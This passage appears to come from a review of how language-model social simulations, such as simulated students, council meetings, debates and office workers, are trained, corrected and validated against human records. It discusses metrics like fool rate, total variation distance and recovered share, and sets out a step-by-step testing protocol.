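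The filter was a classifier built from the real logs. It accepted a generated session if more than half of the weighted votes of the most similar real sessions went to the intended profile, and if the session was not unusually far from that profile's real students. There are several likely reasons why this helped so little:

- **Selection adds no new behaviour.** The filter can only choose from what the model already does. In the pharmacy, it accepted no sessions at all for two of the five profiles, so there was nothing to train on.
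- **The classifier and the supervised training used the same logs.** A model that had already trained on those 140 students had little left to learn from a comparison with them.
- **The classifier saw only summary figures.** A session with the right number of experiments could pass even if individual actions made no sense. When the model chose one action at a time, a third of its sessions after both kinds of training contained mechanical repetition.
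- **The filter favoured typical students.** The limit on distance was the 95th percentile among real students of the profile, so about one real student in 20 would have failed it.

Radmehr and colleagues give the first three reasons; the last follows from how they set the limit. They ran only one cycle, with at most 100 accepted sessions per profile. More cycles might find more good sessions, but repeated selection tends to reduce variety. Scarlatos and colleagues, whom they cite, found a similar pattern using 2,000 real tutoring dialogues. Supervised training improved most aspects of the simulated students, and training on preferences added little.

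### When only three real sessions are available

New learning platforms rarely have 140 logs, so a second experiment allowed only three real sessions per profile and used GPT-OSS-120B as a teacher. The teacher generated new sessions in the style of the three real ones and kept those that passed its own checklist. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the sessions it kept. In another condition, Qwen generated the sessions, the teacher only scored them, and the researchers trained Qwen on the accepted ones.

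| Training, all with planning | Pharmacy (density / coverage / pass) | Physics (density / coverage / pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Three real sessions in the prompt | 37 / 5 / 42 | 22 / 7 / 16 |
| Qwen's own sessions, selected by the teacher | 61 / 15 / 69 | 35 / 13 / 23 |
| The teacher's demonstrations | 82 / 26 / 96 | 58 / 36 / 49 |
| For comparison: logs of 140 students | 65 / 51 / 73 | 46 / 48 / 48 |

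The teacher's scores worked better than the classifier had, probably because the teacher evaluated individual actions and checked for each profile's typical behaviours. Its demonstrations worked better still, because they included behaviour that Qwen rarely produced on its own. As before, reward-ranked fine-tuning after the demonstrations brought no significant improvement.

Simulated students trained on the teacher's demonstrations had higher density and passed the judge's test more often than those trained on the 140 real logs, but they covered fewer real students, only about half as many in the pharmacy. They convincingly imitated the most typical students. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would conclude that the teacher's demonstrations are better training data than the real logs.

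The pass rate may also be too favourable to the teacher, because GPT-OSS-120B was both teacher and judge, though with different prompts and criteria. Its profile labels matched the human labels in all 100 sessions the researchers checked, so it is probably a good judge of profiles, but it may still prefer sessions in its own style. In the pharmacy, Qwen's coverage after training was almost exactly the same as its teacher's (26.0 and 25.9 percent), which suggests that demonstrations can pass on the limits of the teacher's knowledge.

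### Recognisable speakers in simulated meetings

Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained agents on transcripts of the people the agents simulate. They used public Zoom recordings of a court of appeals in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand, totalling 1.72 million words. Their software identified each speaker from the name highlighted on the screen. GPT-5 then labelled each contribution with what the speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion or asking for clarification.

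Three large models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) were trained to produce a given speaker's next contribution, with or without these action tags. They then simulated whole meetings, in which agents spoke in rotation until a simulated clock ran out. Versions of the models without this training ran the same kind of simulation with only a detailed prompt about each speaker.

To measure how much an agent sounds like its real counterpart, Merrill and Srivastava trained programs to recognise the speakers. The fool rate uses a separate program C_s for each speaker s, which decides whether a line is by that person or by somebody else:

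fool rate(s) = (1/N_s) Σᵢ 1[C_s accepts xᵢ]

Here x₁ to x_N are the N_s lines of the agent that plays s. Speaker attribution accuracy uses a single program, A, which has to pick the speaker from the whole list:

attribution accuracy = (1/N) Σ_s Σᵢ 1[A(xᵢ) = s]

where N is the number of lines by all agents. Attribution is the harder test. A polite question about the budget could come from the chair of the school board, and so could fool the chair's program, but it could equally come from most of the other members.

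These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how real speakers would do, but the paper's results for the recognition programs allow a rough comparison.

| Lines | Fool rate | Attribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted agents | 0.26–0.38 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Trained agents | 0.51–0.61 | 0.26–0.33 |
| Real speakers, held-out lines | about 0.87 | about 0.57 |

The last row is an average over the 21 real speakers. The same results imply that about 27 percent of lines by other people also fool a speaker's program. Random guessing among six to eight speakers would give an attribution accuracy of about 0.15. The prompted agents were therefore hardly more recognisable as the people they imitated than a random colleague would be. Training moved the fool rate about halfway from the prompted agents' level to the real speakers' level, and attribution accuracy somewhat less than halfway.

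The gap depends on the set-up. In a separate comparison of prompts, models trained with action tags had an attribution accuracy of 0.45, which rose to 0.61 when the prompt left out a numerical summary of the speaker's habits. The 0.61 is slightly higher than the accuracy for the real speakers, so these agents may have exaggerated people's mannerisms.

### Stability over a meeting

Merrill and Srivastava measured drift by comparing the first and last tenth of each simulated meeting. Attribution accuracy changed, up or down, by an average of 0.128 for prompted agents and 0.080 for trained ones. Training reduced the size of this change in 12 of 18 comparisons, each covering one model and one institution, with or without action tags. The biggest difference was in the simulated court with action tags, where the accuracy of prompted GPT-OSS agents fell by 0.448 during the hearing, while that of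 trained ones rose by 0.127.

Trained agents often became more recognisable as the meeting went on. The researchers suggest this is because the training examples included earlier dialogue, which a simulation lacks at the start.

The results for the fool rate were less favourable. Averaged over the three institutions, its change was larger after training in four of the six combinations of model and tagging. For GPT-OSS with tags, the change went from −0.02 to +0.14. These changes were mostly increases, so they partly reflect agents that started badly and improved. Measuring only the size of a change treats this improvement as instability, even though the agent is getting closer to the person it plays.

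Neither figure measures how much a real speaker changes during a meeting. People may well be harder to recognise during the opening formalities than in the middle of an argument. Running the recognition programs on the first and last tenth of the real meetings would show how much change a faithful simulation should have.

Another reason for caution is that each agent is given only the last 1,024 tokens of the conversation, or about 750 words, while the real transcripts average between 11,700 and 19,400 words. The short window probably makes the agents more stable, because a long conversation never builds up after the persona and every step resembles the training examples. But an agent playing a council member who attacks a budget in the first half-hour can't refer back to that speech when the vote comes.

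GPT-5's ratings of the meetings are consistent with this concern, though they don't isolate its cause. With action tags, training made the agents' votes less consistent with their earlier statements for all three models. Without tags, the results were mixed. Training raised responsiveness, meaning how often agents properly answered a question or request, from about 0.47 to 0.80 for Qwen and from about 0.55 to 0.66 for GPT-OSS, but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.66 for Llama.

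Some failures could be reduced without retraining. When the agenda called for a vote, the prompted meetings rarely reached one, with rates between 0.09 and 0.17. Training raised these to between 0.30 and 0.55. But giving the untrained models a timed agenda and having them state the time before they spoke raised the rate to 0.33 for GPT-OSS, 0.50 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. For Qwen and Llama, that was more than training achieved. Real council members can see a clock, so it makes sense to check what information the agents lack before retraining them.

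Merrill and Srivastava also showed crowd workers a real and a simulated excerpt side by side, and the workers picked out the real one only 45.5 percent of the time. The excerpts were four contributions long, so the result suggests that the simulation is plausible over a few seconds of reading, but it cannot reveal drift.

### Debates with better style and worse opinions

Chuang and colleagues had less success when they trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on their recorded debates. They divided the data in three ways, to test the models on a later round of the same debates, on new groups of people, or on new topics. Each training set had between about 2,250 and 2,600 examples. These are GPT-4o mini's results for new groups:

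| | Real history: before → after | Everything simulated: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in message length | 34.7 → 12.6 | 57.3 → 15.0 |
| Word overlap (higher is better) | 0.11 → 0.15 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Similarity of meaning (higher is better) | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.43 → 0.38 |
| Gap in stance (lower is better) | 1.11 → 1.14 | 1.26 → 1.41 |

After retraining, the agents wrote messages of about the right length and used slightly more of the words that people used, but what they said was further from what their human counterparts had said. Across both models, three divisions of the data and three simulation set-ups, the gap in stance grew in 15 of 18 tests on held-out data, and similarity of meaning fell in 17. The results were mostly worse even on the training data, so a failure to generalise doesn't fully explain the decline.

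Part of the problem may be that all the training examples came from real conversations. When Llama continued a real conversation in a new group, training lowered the share of its messages that were on topic from 90 to 60 percent, close to the 58 percent for people. When the trained agents generated the whole conversation, the share fell to 38 percent. The model had apparently learned how often people go off topic, but not how they return to it after several off-topic messages in a row. This looks like the compounding error described earlier, though untrained agents also went off topic more when they generated the whole conversation.

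The amount of data may matter too. Münker and colleagues' imitation of X users was much weaker in German, perhaps partly because there was far less German data.

Another approach, used in *HumanLM* (2026), is to train simulated users on the inferred states of mind behind responses instead of on their wording. Of the people who compared its responses with their own, 55.9 percent called them mostly similar or nearly identical, compared with 45.0 percent for the best competing method. The people being simulated know better than a stranger what they would say, but they rated only single responses.

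The stance measure may also be unfair to the trained debaters. Suppose a person's messages are equally likely to have a stance of −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5, depending on what comes to mind. An agent that always takes the middle position will be 1.33 points away from the person's message on average. An agent that takes each of the three stances equally often, as the person does, will be 1.78 points away on average, because its message and the person's often fall on opposite sides. A model that became more humanlike could therefore get a worse score. Chuang and colleagues did not report whether training restored the spread of opinion within groups, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

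### One recorded answer is one draw

Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* that a faithful agent should give each possible answer with the same probability as the person it simulates, not just reproduce the recorded answer. The same person may order different dishes from the same menu, or answer the same survey question differently when asked twice, so a recorded answer is only one of several they might have given.

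For example, suppose someone who is asked what matters most in a job would say salary with a probability of 40 percent, stability with 30 percent, personal interest with 20 percent and work-life balance with 10 percent. Three models try to simulate this person:

| Model | Total variation distance from the person | Correct if the record says "salary"? | Correct if the record says "stability"? |
|---|---|---|---|
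| Has exactly these probabilities | 0 | yes | no |
| Always says salary | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Always says stability | 0.7 | no | yes |

The usual accuracy test compares a model's most likely answer with the recorded one, so the perfect model and the one that always outputs "salary" get the same score. If the person happened to answer "stability" that day, the worst of the three models scores highest.

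Training can go wrong in the same way. A model that fits its single recorded answer perfectly gives that answer a probability of 1. Its total variation distance from the person is then 1 − pⱼ, where pⱼ is the true probability of the recorded answer. In the example, that is between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on what the person happened to say. Wang and colleagues measure how serious the problem is with a subjectivity coefficient,

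s = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where K is the number of options. It is 0 if the person would always give the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally likely. The example has an s of 0.92. A coding problem with one right answer has an s near 0, which is why training on single answers works well there.

In a long simulation, an overconfident agent would make the same choice every time a situation recurs. That would contribute to the lack of day-to-day variation in Cheng and colleagues' simulated office workers, although there were other causes.

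In practice, a model uses the same weights to predict similar people, whereas the argument about training assumes that it can memorise every case separately. If 40 out of 100 similar people answered "salary", a model that can't tell them apart minimises its average loss by giving "salary" a probability of 40 percent. Ordinary supervised training can therefore learn the spread of answers from single records, as long as there are enough similar people and the developer stops training before the model memorises their individual answers.

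### Pooling the answers of similar people

Wang and colleagues build this kind of sharing into the training data. Their method has four steps:

1. Group all records in which people chose from the same options.
2. For each record, find the others in its group with the most similar person and situation.
3. Replace the recorded answer with the shares of answers among these neighbours. If five of ten said salary, three stability and two personal interest, the new label is 50, 30, 20 and 0 percent.
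4. Train the model to match these shares.

A wide neighbourhood gives a more reliable estimate of the shares but includes people who are less alike. The method therefore adjusts the radius to how uncertain the answer seems:

r = C × (K_eff / n)^(1/(d+2)), with K_eff = (Σ √pₖ)²

Here n is the number of records in the group, d is the dimension of the space in which the program measures similarity, and C is a constant that the researchers set by experiment. K_eff, the effective number of options, is 1 if one answer is certain and K if all are equally likely. In the job example it is about 3.8. Since the true probabilities are unknown, the program uses the model's current ones and updates them during training.

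To test this, Wang and colleagues asked 193 people 100 survey questions. Each person distributed balls over the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on the answers of about 165 of the people, using only the option with the most balls, and then tested its predictions against the full distributions from the other 28.

| Training | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
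|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 4.28 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.540 | 4.14 |
| Supervised, on single answers | 0.395 | 1.29 |
| Supervised, on pooled answers | 0.272 | 0.29 |

Pooling similar people's answers helped most on questions where the answers were uncertain. Where answers were nearly certain, training on single answers gave a slightly better total variation distance. Pooling everyone's answers to the same question also beat training on single answers, but by less than pooling similar people's answers did.

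The advantage may be smaller with ordinary records. Each single answer in this experiment was the person's favourite option rather than a random draw, so someone who would choose salary 40 percent of the time and stability 30 percent always appeared in the training data as "salary". Training on favourites makes a model overconfident in a way that training on actual choices wouldn't. The balls also record what people expect they would do, which may differ from what they do. The same 100 questions appeared in training and testing, so the experiment shows that the method works for new people but doesn't test it on new questions.

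Wang and colleagues leave sequences of actions and groups of agents for future work, and pooling will be harder for both. It might suit a simulation with few possible actions, such as the labour market in which every worker chooses between four responses each year. In free conversation, hardly any two people have the same history by the tenth message, so there are few neighbours to pool.

Pooled records also don't show whether one person's behaviour varies or several people behave differently. In the earlier example of an office where half the staff always eat lunch at their desks, pooling single records from similar colleagues would give every agent a 50 percent label for eating there. Each agent would then choose at random each day, which gets everybody's habits wrong. Avoiding this requires several records of the same person in similar situations, or personal details that distinguish those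 who eat at their desks from those who don't.

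## Testing whether a correction loop restored realism

Each test described so far has only some parts of a good test. Leins and colleagues compared corrected conversations with uncorrected ones, but they had no records of real students. Radmehr and colleagues had such records but ran only one cycle of selection and retraining. Tang and colleagues ran several rounds of correction, but the model that corrected the agents also graded them. A test that combines the good parts can show whether a loop made the agents more like people, or only more like they were at the start of the run or more like what the judge rates as realistic.

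### The test, step by step

1. Run the simulation without correction, from the same personas, memories and opening events. Agents can move closer to people by themselves, as Cheng and colleagues' office workers did between morning and afternoon, and the loop shouldn't get the credit for that.
2. Run it again with corrections on a fixed schedule, adding about as much text to the prompts as the loop does. This version needs no judge, so it shows how much the judging contributes. For Leins and colleagues' simulated student, repeating the persona on a schedule worked almost as well as waiting for a judge's score to cross a threshold.
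3. Choose a scorer that took no part in correcting or training the agents. Otherwise a better score may only mean that the agents have adapted to the scorer.
4. Compare the agents with held-out records of people from the same time window, because people also change during the day.
5. Make the runs longer than those that the developer used to design or train the loop. Errors that build up slowly may not appear within the length for which the developer tuned it.
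6. Repeat every version with several random seeds, the starting numbers for a program's random choices. With one run of each, a lucky run looks like a successful correction.
7. Measure variety as well as averages. A loop that turns every worker into the average worker could get all the averages right.
8. Check whether the study's final conclusion changes in the right direction. An office manager who uses the simulation wants to know what to do about meeting rooms, and a smaller distance from the records doesn't guarantee better advice.

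### Independent records and scorers

Records the developer held out may still be in the language model's training data. A model trained on accounts of a famous experiment can reproduce its result from memory. According to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), this can happen even when researchers remove identifying details from the prompt, because the model may infer which events the prompt describes. Private logs, or records newer than the model, are safer to test against.

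A developer who retrains repeatedly also needs more than one set of held-out records. If the developer decides when to stop retraining by measuring how closely the simulation matches the people in one set, that set has helped to build the simulation, so the final test needs records from different people.

Using a different judge for the test is a partial solution. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains simulated users to write replies that a judge model mistakes for the real user's. A Qwen model judges the replies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges them in the test. This should expose a simulator that has only learned the training judge's quirks, but two language models can be wrong about people in the same way.

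Small improvements are also the hardest for a judge to detect. For *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the researchers took 100 pairs of simulated conversations that GPT-5.4 mini had scored and marked which one in each pair was more faithful to the original user. The model's ranking matched theirs for 38 of the 39 pairs whose scores differed by three points or more, but for only 33 of the 41 whose scores differed by one. The sample left out pairs that the model scored equally. The overall agreement of 88 percent therefore overstates how reliably the judge can detect a one-point improvement from a correction loop. When a program can count the behaviour, such as minutes at a computer, the test doesn't need a judge.

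### How much of the gap the loop closed

In the office example, the uncorrected agents ended the day at a total variation distance of 0.15 from people and 0.20 from their own starting behavior. Suppose a correction loop brings them back to exactly the shares of time they started with. The next table compares this loop with a scheduled reminder and with agents that change exactly as people do. All the numbers are invented, and the shares are percentages of late-afternoon time.

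| | Computer | Conversation | Meal | Break | Out | Distance from own opening | Distance from late people | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Agents, uncorrected | 40 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0% |
| Agents, scheduled reminder | 47 | 33 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 42% |
| Agents, correction loop | 55 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 42% |
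| Agents that change as people do | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 83% |

The last column is

share recovered = (D₀ − D₁) / (D₀ − F)

where D₀ is the uncorrected agents' distance from late human behaviour, D₁ is the corrected agents' distance, and F is the human-to-human floor, here 0.03. The loop recovered 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 of a possible 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12, or 42 percent.

The loop and the reminder did equally well when the agents were compared with people, so the judge in the loop added nothing. A developer who measured only drift from the opening would instead conclude that the loop had solved the problem and that the reminder had removed about a third of it. Even the agents in the last row don't reach the floor, because they have taken too few breaks since the morning, and preventing drift doesn't correct a mismatch that was there from the start.

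The recovered share only summarizes three distances in one number. A share of 42 percent doesn't mean that the simulation is 42 percent realistic, and another measure, such as the number of switches between activities, would give a different share. The share also becomes erratic when the uncorrected agents are already near the floor. In the morning, when they are only 0.05 from people, an improvement of 0.01 would count as a recovery of 50 percent.

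*MirrorBench* (2026), a test of simulated users in conversation, applies a related idea to judge scores. It has the judge compare a human conversation with itself and treats the resulting score as the ceiling for human behaviour. This ceiling is demanding because a second real person in the same situation would not say exactly the same things.

Chance can hide or exaggerate a recovery. Suppose the distances of 0.15 and 0.10 are each averages over five runs, with the uncorrected runs ending at 0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.19, and the corrected ones at 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13. A developer who ran each version once could find anything from a recovery of 75 percent to a loss of 25 percent. Adding agents to a single run doesn't replace repeated runs, because agents in the same run influence one another.

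Running more seeds doesn't help if the result depends on the prompt's format. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, written as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Across 30 runs of ten rounds for each format, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The same format change moved another model's rate by only 1 point.

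Prompt formatting is a particular concern for correction loops because most of them add text to the prompt. If a reminder arrives as a bulleted list, the layout might change the agents' behaviour more than the content does. Giving the scheduled correction the same format would help separate the two effects, as would testing a version of the loop that words the same instructions differently.

### How failures appear in the results

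The easiest failure to recognise is a judge's score that keeps rising while the simulation's distance from real people stays the same or grows, as in the earlier job-market example. Recognising it requires measuring both after every round, because comparing only the first and last rounds could miss the point at which the loop stopped helping.

Shrinking variety is harder to notice. Taillandier and colleagues propose an index for it:

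DHI(t) = 1 − Var(Xₜ) / Var(X₀)

Here Var(Xₜ) is the variance between agents at step t, for instance in their opinions on a topic. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. The baseline is the agents' own starting variance, so a group that starts with a variance of 1 and stays there gets a perfect 0, even if the variance among real people is 4. Calculating the variance among real people over the same time window avoids this problem. Taillandier and colleagues propose the index but have not tested it.

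They also warn that stability checks miss agents that have all settled on the model's default behaviour, the kind of plateau described earlier.

A simulation can match people's average behavior but show less variety than they do. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation of a game in which every player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4's most frequent answers, 33, 50 and 66, were also popular with people, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people did.

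Agents may also stop changing when people would change. Suppose the office manager wants to know whether a ban on afternoon meetings would give people more time at their computers, and another office has already tried one.

| Late-afternoon time at the computer | Without the ban | With the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 52% | +7 |
| Agents, uncorrected | 40% | 49% | +9 |
| Agents, correction loop | 55% | 55% | 0 |

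A correction loop can bring agents closer to the human records and still lead a study to the wrong conclusion. The uncorrected agents are further from people overall, but the manager would get roughly the right answer from them. The loop corrects every change from the agents' opening behavior, including the change that the ban should cause, so the manager would conclude that the ban does nothing.

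*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures how users' feedback changes after an AI assistant makes a mistake, and compares the change in simulated users with the change in real ones. However, its overall score averages this result with three other kinds of measure, so a simulator that hardly reacts to mistakes could still do well.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people worked through 165 tasks with AI assistants, and 31 language models then played the users in the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. A developer relying on such simulations might release an assistant that isn't ready. A useful correction would bring the assistants' success rate with simulated users closer to their rate with real ones.

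The procedure in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* can check simulations of psychological experiments one conclusion at a time. A developer could run it with and without the correction loop to see which human effects appear or disappear.

Finally, the improvement may vanish in a new setting. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that trained agents may do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data. This matters because people often build simulations to learn what would happen under conditions that don't exist yet. If a loop recovers 42 percent of the gap in one office and none in the next, it has probably learned the habits of the first office. Testing separately on new days, new people and new offices would show how far the improvement extends.

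### How researchers validate simulations in practice

Few published simulations meet even part of this standard. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) say that a validation should check the mechanism or outcome that the simulation is about, use data from people, and cover several runs. This paper is the published version of the review that found 15 of 35 papers relying only on subjective judgements. Subjective judgement was the main method in 22 of the papers, and most of the 35 relied on a single run.

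Larooij and Törnberg also found that researchers often validate the wrong thing. For example, a realistic writing style is little evidence that a simulation can predict how a change to a social media platform's algorithm would affect its users. It would be better to check how often the agents share posts and how they respond to what they see. The review is limited because one person classified all the papers and the search ended in March 2025.

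Cost partly explains the single runs. In Larooij and Törnberg's example, 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the language model. At June 2025 prices, one run would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1. Comparing a correction loop with no correction and with scheduled correction, using 30 seeds for each, takes 90 runs. These would cost $450 with the cheapest model or $9,000 with GPT-4.1, not counting the judge. Most research groups can afford the cheaper test, though a small model's results may not carry over to a larger one.

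The largest audit so far is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), which covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The name is an acronym of six requirements:

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | agents differ in background, thinking or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | agents respond to one another, not to the researcher's summaries | 92.6% |
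| Memory | agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | the prompt doesn't tell agents to show the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | most of the tested models can't identify the aim of the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | the researchers compare the results with data on real people, not just a theory | 36.1% |

The percentages exclude studies that didn't report enough detail. Of the studies, 91.1 percent broke at least one principle, and only 14 (2.4 percent) met all six.

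The auditors tested whether models were unaware of an experiment's purpose by giving six recent models the instructions from each study and asking what the experiment was about. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases, compared with 50.8 percent for older models in an earlier pilot with 39 papers. A model that recognises an experiment may reproduce the textbook result instead of behaving like a participant. The auditors conclude that this problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered a different set of studies, which could also explain the difference.

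Minimal control matters most for correction loops, because a correction tells agents how to behave. One study the auditors reran simulated the spread of fake news and told agents in its prompt to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. With this instruction, 56 percent of the agents ended up believing the news, compared with 33 percent without it. Similarly, a monitor that keeps telling agents to be stubborn will produce a stubborn population, so the developer can't present the stubbornness as a finding.

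The auditors reran five studies in all, and the reported effect often shrank or disappeared when they enforced the principles. In one case, the growth of a social network, the original pattern remained. The reruns show how much the results depend on the design, but they are weaker evidence about which design simulates people more accurately, because they mostly compare one simulation with another.

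Wu and colleagues' review of 21 prominent studies is somewhat more encouraging. All but one study at least partly tested whether the results held up under different prompts, models or settings, and 18 limited their claims to broad patterns in group behaviour. Fourteen compared their agents' average behaviour with that of people, but only nine of these also compared how much individuals varied, and most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people.

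### How much testing a purpose requires

Many researchers would object that the full protocol is too demanding for a simulation not intended for prediction. Wu and colleagues argue that social simulations should mainly explain patterns and suggest hypotheses, and that copying reality in detail can even hinder this. Their example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 work, which showed how a few simple rules can produce segregated neighbourhoods. It did not reproduce any particular city, so measuring how closely it matched one would not have shown its value. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, consider language-model simulations already good enough for pilot studies and exploration.

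Ye and colleagues also think that the evidence should depend on the claim. They distinguish between exploring a possibility, explaining a mechanism and evaluating a policy. Applied to the protocol, their distinction gives roughly this:

| Claim | What the test should show | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| This pattern could occur | it appears with other seeds, wordings and models | most human records |
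| This is why the pattern occurs | it depends on the proposed cause, and agents respond to that cause as people do | an exact match in overall shares |
| This policy would work | agents respond realistically to a similar policy that people have experienced | nothing |

According to *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the requirements also depend on how open-ended the simulation is and how much harm a mistake could do.

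The comparison with Schelling is of limited help to language-model simulations. Anyone can inspect his rules and see why the neighbourhoods separate, but, as Larooij and Törnberg point out, a language model doesn't show why an agent made a particular choice. A researcher who gives up the match with human records therefore can't always offer a clear explanation instead. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns against treating believable agents as a substitute for that explanation, since each agent can be convincing while the simulation as a whole gets the causes wrong.

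Taillandier and colleagues suggest testing an explanation by replacing the agents with simple ones that ignore each other and choose at random, with the same overall frequencies as the originals. If opinions still converge or split in the same way, the conversations between the original agents don't explain the result. For a correction loop, this test could show that the corrections only set the right frequencies, which a few lines of ordinary code could do with less computation.

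The argument for lighter testing also applies less to the correction loop than to the simulation. Researchers can explore a hypothesis without human records, but they need those records to claim that a correction restored realism, because that is a claim about real people. Researchers without such records can treat the loop as a design choice and report whether the pattern they are studying appears both with and without it.

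A researcher who needs a reliable estimate can also leave the agents imperfect and correct the result. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) contrasts this approach, called statistical calibration, with repairs such as better prompts and retraining, which suit exploration. Calibration uses a sample of human data to adjust for the simulation's errors. In the office example, the uncorrected agents overestimated the effect of the meeting ban by 2 points in the office with human records. If they predict a rise of 6 points for a new office, the adjusted estimate is 4. This assumes that the error is the same in both offices, and a real analysis would need to estimate the error from more than one office. The looped agents would be of no use here because they predict no change in any office.
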